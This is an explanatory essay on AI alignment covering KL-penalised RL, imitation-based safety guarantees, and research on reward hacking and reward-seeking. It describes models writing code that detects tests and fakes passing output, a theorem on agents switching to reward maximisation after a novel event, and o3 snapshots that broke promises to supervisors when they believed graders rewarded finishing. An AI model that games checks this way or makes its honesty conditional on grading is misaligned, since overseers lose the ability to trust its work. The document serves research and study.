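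He also thought language models had made Yudkowsky's 2018 doubts about inexact copies less convincing, because imperfect imitators seemed likely to do useful work, and to broadly agree with people about what one ought to do, well before they became dangerous optimizers. A critic replied that saying what one ought to do is different from doing it. People write that lying is wrong and also lie, and a good imitator of their text will learn both.

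Another researcher argued that training an imitator could eventually produce a sophisticated agent instead, if the training favors simplicity. A program that describes a human brain directly has to be long because the brain is very complicated. An agent could work out some of the same details from general knowledge, such as how evolution shaped the brain. An agent that reasons its way to human behavior might therefore be a simpler explanation of the data than a plain description of a human.

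This depends on what training favors. A commenter pointed out that simple general-purpose learning methods tend to need a lot of computation, while a network has only a limited amount for each prediction, so the agent would be harder to fit. The reply was that, among the programs that do fit, training favors those that use fewer parameters and doesn't directly reward speed. The researcher thought it plausible that 2022's language models hadn't reached this point, but couldn't name a milestone that would show they were getting close.

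## Adding reinforcement learning to an imitator: how the human baseline is kept or lost

Many replies in defense of imitators assume that training rewards only imitation, but developers rarely stop there. A pretrained language model can write like an expert or like a crank. Developers want the expert, so they add reinforcement learning, which trains the model to maximize a reward. To keep its behavior close to human behavior, they have usually penalized the model for moving away from its pretrained version, though some have now dropped the penalty.

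### The penalized objective

Training from human feedback usually starts with people comparing pairs of a language model's answers and marking the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

With no other term in the objective, training would favor whichever answers the reward model overrates most. So developers subtract a penalty. Let π₀(a) be the starting model's probability of giving answer a, π(a) the new model's probability, and r(a) the reward. Training tries to maximize

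average of r(a) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β sets the price of departing from the starting model. This is the strict direction of the KL divergence, which is hard to use with recordings of a person but easy to use here, because a pretrained model supplies a probability for every possible answer.

The best policy under this objective is

π\*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange:

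r(a) = β × ln( π\*(a) / π₀(a) ) + β × ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

The formula has two reassuring consequences. An answer that the imitator would never give keeps a probability of zero. Answers with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities, so the new model chooses among them as the imitator would.

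It is less reassuring about rare answers with high rewards. Take the human trader who is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, one of which crashes the market. Suppose the crash plan earns a reward of 10 and every other plan earns 0. With β = 1, the crash plan has a weight of 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, while the other 999 plans have a combined weight of about 1. The model therefore chooses the crash plan about 96% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it at most 1% of the time.

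| β | Probability of the crash plan | Increase over the human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27% | 2.7 times |
| 4.3 | 1.0% | 10 times |
| 2 | 13% | 129 times |
| 1 | 96% | 957 times |

Unlike the quantilizer's cap, the KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become, because a high enough reward outweighs the penalty. If rewards always lie between 0 and a known maximum R, however, no action can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely. In this example, β = 4.3 gives roughly the quantilizer's tenfold limit, but a good plan with a reward of 1 then becomes only about 25% more likely, so the training hardly improves ordinary decisions.

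### Close to the copy, far from the person

Another problem with the penalty is that it keeps the new model close to an imitation of the person designers trust, rather than to the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that being close to a good imitation doesn't ensure being close to the person.

Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and an imitator takes it 1% of the time. KL(person, imitator) is only about 0.01, so the imitator is a good copy by the usual training measure. If an agent then behaves exactly like the imitator, KL(agent, imitator) is zero, but KL(agent, person) is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes. Ordinary imitation training can make KL(person, imitator) small, and the penalty can make KL(agent, imitator) small, but neither controls KL(agent, person).

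Their main theorem shows how an optimizer could exploit this gap. It concerns an idealized imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior, and so considers every computer program and favors shorter ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the person well. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts that the person will start maximizing a particular reward.
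2. The second program is longer, but only by the number of bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and a search for a high-scoring policy. Call this number Δ.
3. Until the event happens, both programs fit the data equally well. The imitator therefore can't rule out the second one, and gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward is doing something the imitator considered possible. Its total KL penalty, over its whole remaining life, is at most about Δ bits.

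For example, if Δ is 20, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million, and switching adds about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the agent's divergence from the imitator. Most of this is added near the start. After a few such actions, the imitator also assigns a high probability to more of them, so continuing adds almost nothing.

This argument holds whatever the person's character. Even a saint's imitator has never seen what the saint does after the event. More data helps surprisingly little. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the trouble developers of self-driving cars have with road conditions missing from even enormous data sets.

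A designer who knew Δ could still block the switch with a total budget below Δ, if the agent could do useful work within that budget. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse, because a limit of 0.1 would let an agent move 10 percentage points of probability onto the highest-scoring plan. The crash plan could then go from 0.1% to 10.1% even if the imitation of the trader were perfect.

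### The teacher who stopped talking

No real system considers every computer program, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a language model. They used Mixtral, an open model that had only learned to predict text, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a copy with reinforcement learning to play the teacher, while the original played the student. An automatic classifier rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

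The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They had first tried the more common per-token penalty, but it either kept the teacher from learning at all or failed to restrain it once it found a rewarding strategy.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student responded with empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5 each. Since empty replies take up little space, the teacher could collect many of them before the conversation ended, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With a budget of 10 nats, it did the same thing less consistently.

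Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silent turns, the original model also predicted silence. In longer conversations, the same total budget meant a smaller average penalty per token, yet silence was about as common as in shorter ones with the 10-nat budget and more common with the 20-nat budget. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

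A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to do, with certainty, something the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they were right, the agent exceeded the budget relative to real teachers, even though it stayed within it relative to the imitator.

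GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. A silent teacher is harmless, and the experiment tests only part of the theorem. The theorem relies on reward maximization having a short description, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being the best policy. But the experiment shows an optimizer finding a simple pattern, unlike human behavior, to which the imitator gave some probability, and then staying in it with little additional KL divergence.

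### An imitator that asks for help

The idealized imitator fails because it gives some probability to everything it can't rule out. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed a repair in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns to it, and queries the person when the models' predictions differ.

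At each decision, the imitator ranks its models of the person by how probable they are after everything it has seen. It keeps those whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all the models ranked at least as high. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose. Here is an invented case with two plausible models of a trader:

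| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Sell | 40% | 49% | 40% |
| Start a panic | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the trader | | | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two models equal probability would average their predictions and start a panic 0.5% of the time. This imitator never starts one on its own, because Model 1 rules it out.

If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The waiting strategy from the theorem also stops working, because when the new event happens, the models make different predictions about what the person would do, and the imitator asks for help.

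This also addresses a problem that roboticists had left open. DAgger learns from the copy's mistakes, and earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email and cannot restart a relationship that has gone wrong. Their imitator learns on the job and hands over the decision before it acts.

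They proved that the person's true policy stays among the plausible models with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability the imitator gave it at the start. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that is 99.9%. They also bounded how often the imitator asks:

expected sum over all time of (probability of asking)³ ≤ (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

Since the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often. But with the same w and α and only two possible actions, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10^34. The guarantee would therefore still hold if the imitator made one decision per second and asked at every one for longer than the age of the universe.

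The imitator may need far less help in practice. In a small simulation, it used about half a million candidate models of a human travel agent to learn to choose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over about 12,000 requests, the imitator asked for help roughly 490 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But the correct model was among the candidates from the start, and that assumption is the least likely to hold for a real person.

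The bound on disasters is similarly weak. It implies that an event with zero probability when the person acts also has zero probability when the imitator acts, as long as the true model stays on the list. For events that are merely unlikely when the person acts, the bound shrinks too slowly as their probability falls to be useful at any realistic probability.

Nobody knows how to run this imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several models and comparing their predictions would crudely approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe could happen, since all the models might miss the same possibility. They also thought an optimizer kept close to such an imitator might reach "decently-superhuman performance", but probably not the best performance possible.

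An earlier design applied the same caution to pursuing reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps enough models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and picks the policy with the best result under the worst of those models. It can also hand a decision to a human mentor. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and with suitable settings it probably never causes a given kind of event that hasn't happened before. The calculation is again far too large to carry out in practice.

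### Rewarding verified outcomes

While these researchers looked for a safer baseline, developers were giving the baseline less influence. From 2024, they trained reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding a model when its mathematics answer matched the known result or its code passed the tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which started from a model pretrained on human text. *Reinforcement Learning 101* recounts that R1-Zero learned to reason from such checks alone, with no human demonstrations of reasoning.

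David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The rewards could be exam scores or measured carbon dioxide levels, for example. They wrote that developers in fields such as mathematics and programming have nearly used up the human data good enough to improve the best systems, and that imitation can't produce a discovery no human has made. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

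Silver and Sutton objected to human approval for a similar reason. A person who rates an action before seeing its results can't reward a good idea they don't appreciate. MONA accepts that loss in exchange for safety, but Silver and Sutton considered it an unacceptable limit on performance. They also thought human ways of thinking could hold a system back. An AI that learned to reason from people a few thousand years ago, for example, might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits. They acknowledged that moving away from human data could make AI harder to interpret and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

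Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power, but the share going to reinforcement learning has grown quickly. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" to train Grok 4's reasoning. DeepSeek reported that for V3.2, its December 2025 model, training after pretraining used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. Researchers also use programs to produce tasks in bulk. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), for example, describes a system that generated 3,300 checkable environments for training a single model.

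Learning from results can make a system better than the people it copied. AlphaGo first trained on records of human games, and *Reinforcement Learning 101* recounts how it then learned to play better than anything in those records by playing against itself.

Many developers also stopped penalizing distance from the starting model. DAPO, a 2025 training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits this penalty, called the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from the starting model. Omitting it makes sense if its main purpose is to stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward model, since a program that checks answers is harder to exploit.

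The formula for π\* shows that training against a checker can still favor cheating. Suppose an answer that passes the checker earns 1 and any other earns 0. As β approaches zero, π\* becomes the starting model's own distribution, restricted to answers that pass. If the starting model solves a hard programming task honestly once in 10,000 attempts, but once in 1,000 writes code that detects the tests and prints the expected results, then 10 in 11 passing answers are cheats. After training, the model would cheat about 91% of the time. A harder task makes this worse, because honest solutions get rarer while the trick may stay just as easy.

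This calculation describes one ideal endpoint. Actual training takes many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, and without a penalty nothing pulls the model back toward the original. Behavior that was practically impossible for the imitator can therefore gradually become common.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model could learn a different trick for each kind of task, or it could learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this second habit, called reward-seeking, from reward hacking. A game-playing program that spins a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, even though it has no concept of reward. A model that considers faking its test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

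That second case makes reward-seeking hard to measure, because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is probably attending to the grader.

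They used opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. They also did not just state the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognize a test. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users and leadership respectively, and the method mostly identified whom each model had learned to please. However, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

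The researchers then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents.

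They also set honesty against finishing the job. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the work without it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
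|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test given under that belief would have favored it. The results were similar in a separate task where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

This is strong evidence that the late model's honesty depended on its beliefs about grading. It is weaker evidence about released models, because the run left out the safety training they would get. Højmark and colleagues argue that such training might not remove the habit, since a reward-seeker could learn that graders reward good behavior in one more setting. They also cite signs of the habit in later models. For example, when Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8, it found internal signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes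 where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after training on checkable rewards. The effect didn't appear. This was one person's course project, and the o3 run may have involved much more reinforcement learning, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

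One possible explanation is the variety of the tasks. Suppose a model trains in 1,000 environments. A trick that works in only one of them is reinforced only there, while reward-seeking, the habit of asking what the grader wants, can be reinforced in all 1,000. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed.

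*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Training on a wider range of situations, a standard remedy for bad generalization, could therefore encourage reward-seeking.

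A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. Then

change in how common the trait is = covariance of ω and s

For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely on average. Flattery rises to 15% of answers, and the covariance is 0.05. This happens even if the reward doesn't favor flattery, as long as flattering answers happen to be correct more often than others.

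### How much of the human character survives

The same mathematics gives a reason to expect some of the imitator's character to last. If a trait is unrelated to reward, its covariance with ω is zero, and training has no systematic tendency to remove it. For example, rewarding correct proofs may leave a model's manners mostly unchanged.

The starting point can also determine which of several successful strategies becomes dominant. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, strategies that a model already tends to use get more practice, earn more reward and so become still more common. If a model begins as a conscientious assistant that solves problems because the user asked, training may strengthen that motive before it has much chance to reinforce a rarer one, such as pleasing the grader. This account fits Marks and colleagues' observation that personas still predicted assistants'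 behavior after the expansion of reinforcement learning in 2025.

Reinforcement learning can also train character directly. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations improved a model's behavior on several broader alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. Its behavior improved even on subjects outside the training data, and it better resisted prompts to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspected that their synthetic training data wasn't good enough for those models, which may also have had less room to improve.

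These results are encouraging, but they come from the kind of test that the late o3 snapshot could pass whenever it believed that graders valued honesty. Better scores could mean that a model has become more honest or that it has learned what alignment tests reward. Researchers could try to distinguish these by leading the model to believe that its grader does or doesn't value honesty, both before and after the character training. If its honesty stopped depending on those beliefs, that would be much better evidence that the character was its own.
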